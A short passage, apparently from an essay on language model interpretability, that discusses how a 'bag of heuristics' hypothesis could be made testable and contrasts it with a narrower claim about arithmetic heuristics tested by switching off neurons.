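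The hypothesis becomes testable if its proponents limit what counts as a heuristic or how heuristics can combine. For example, they might specify that each heuristic depends on at most five others, or that heuristics don't form long chains. Even then, brittleness alone would not confirm the hypothesis, because an ordered procedure can also fail at one step. Qu and Gomes found signs of four successive stages in the same model that made errors on prompts with misleading clauses.

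The claim about arithmetic is narrower. It concerns rules that each respond to a pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of certain answers. It implied that switching off the neurons for one pattern would hurt performance more on problems with that pattern than on others. Equal harm to both would have been evidence against this claim, but the broad hypothesis was consistent with either result.
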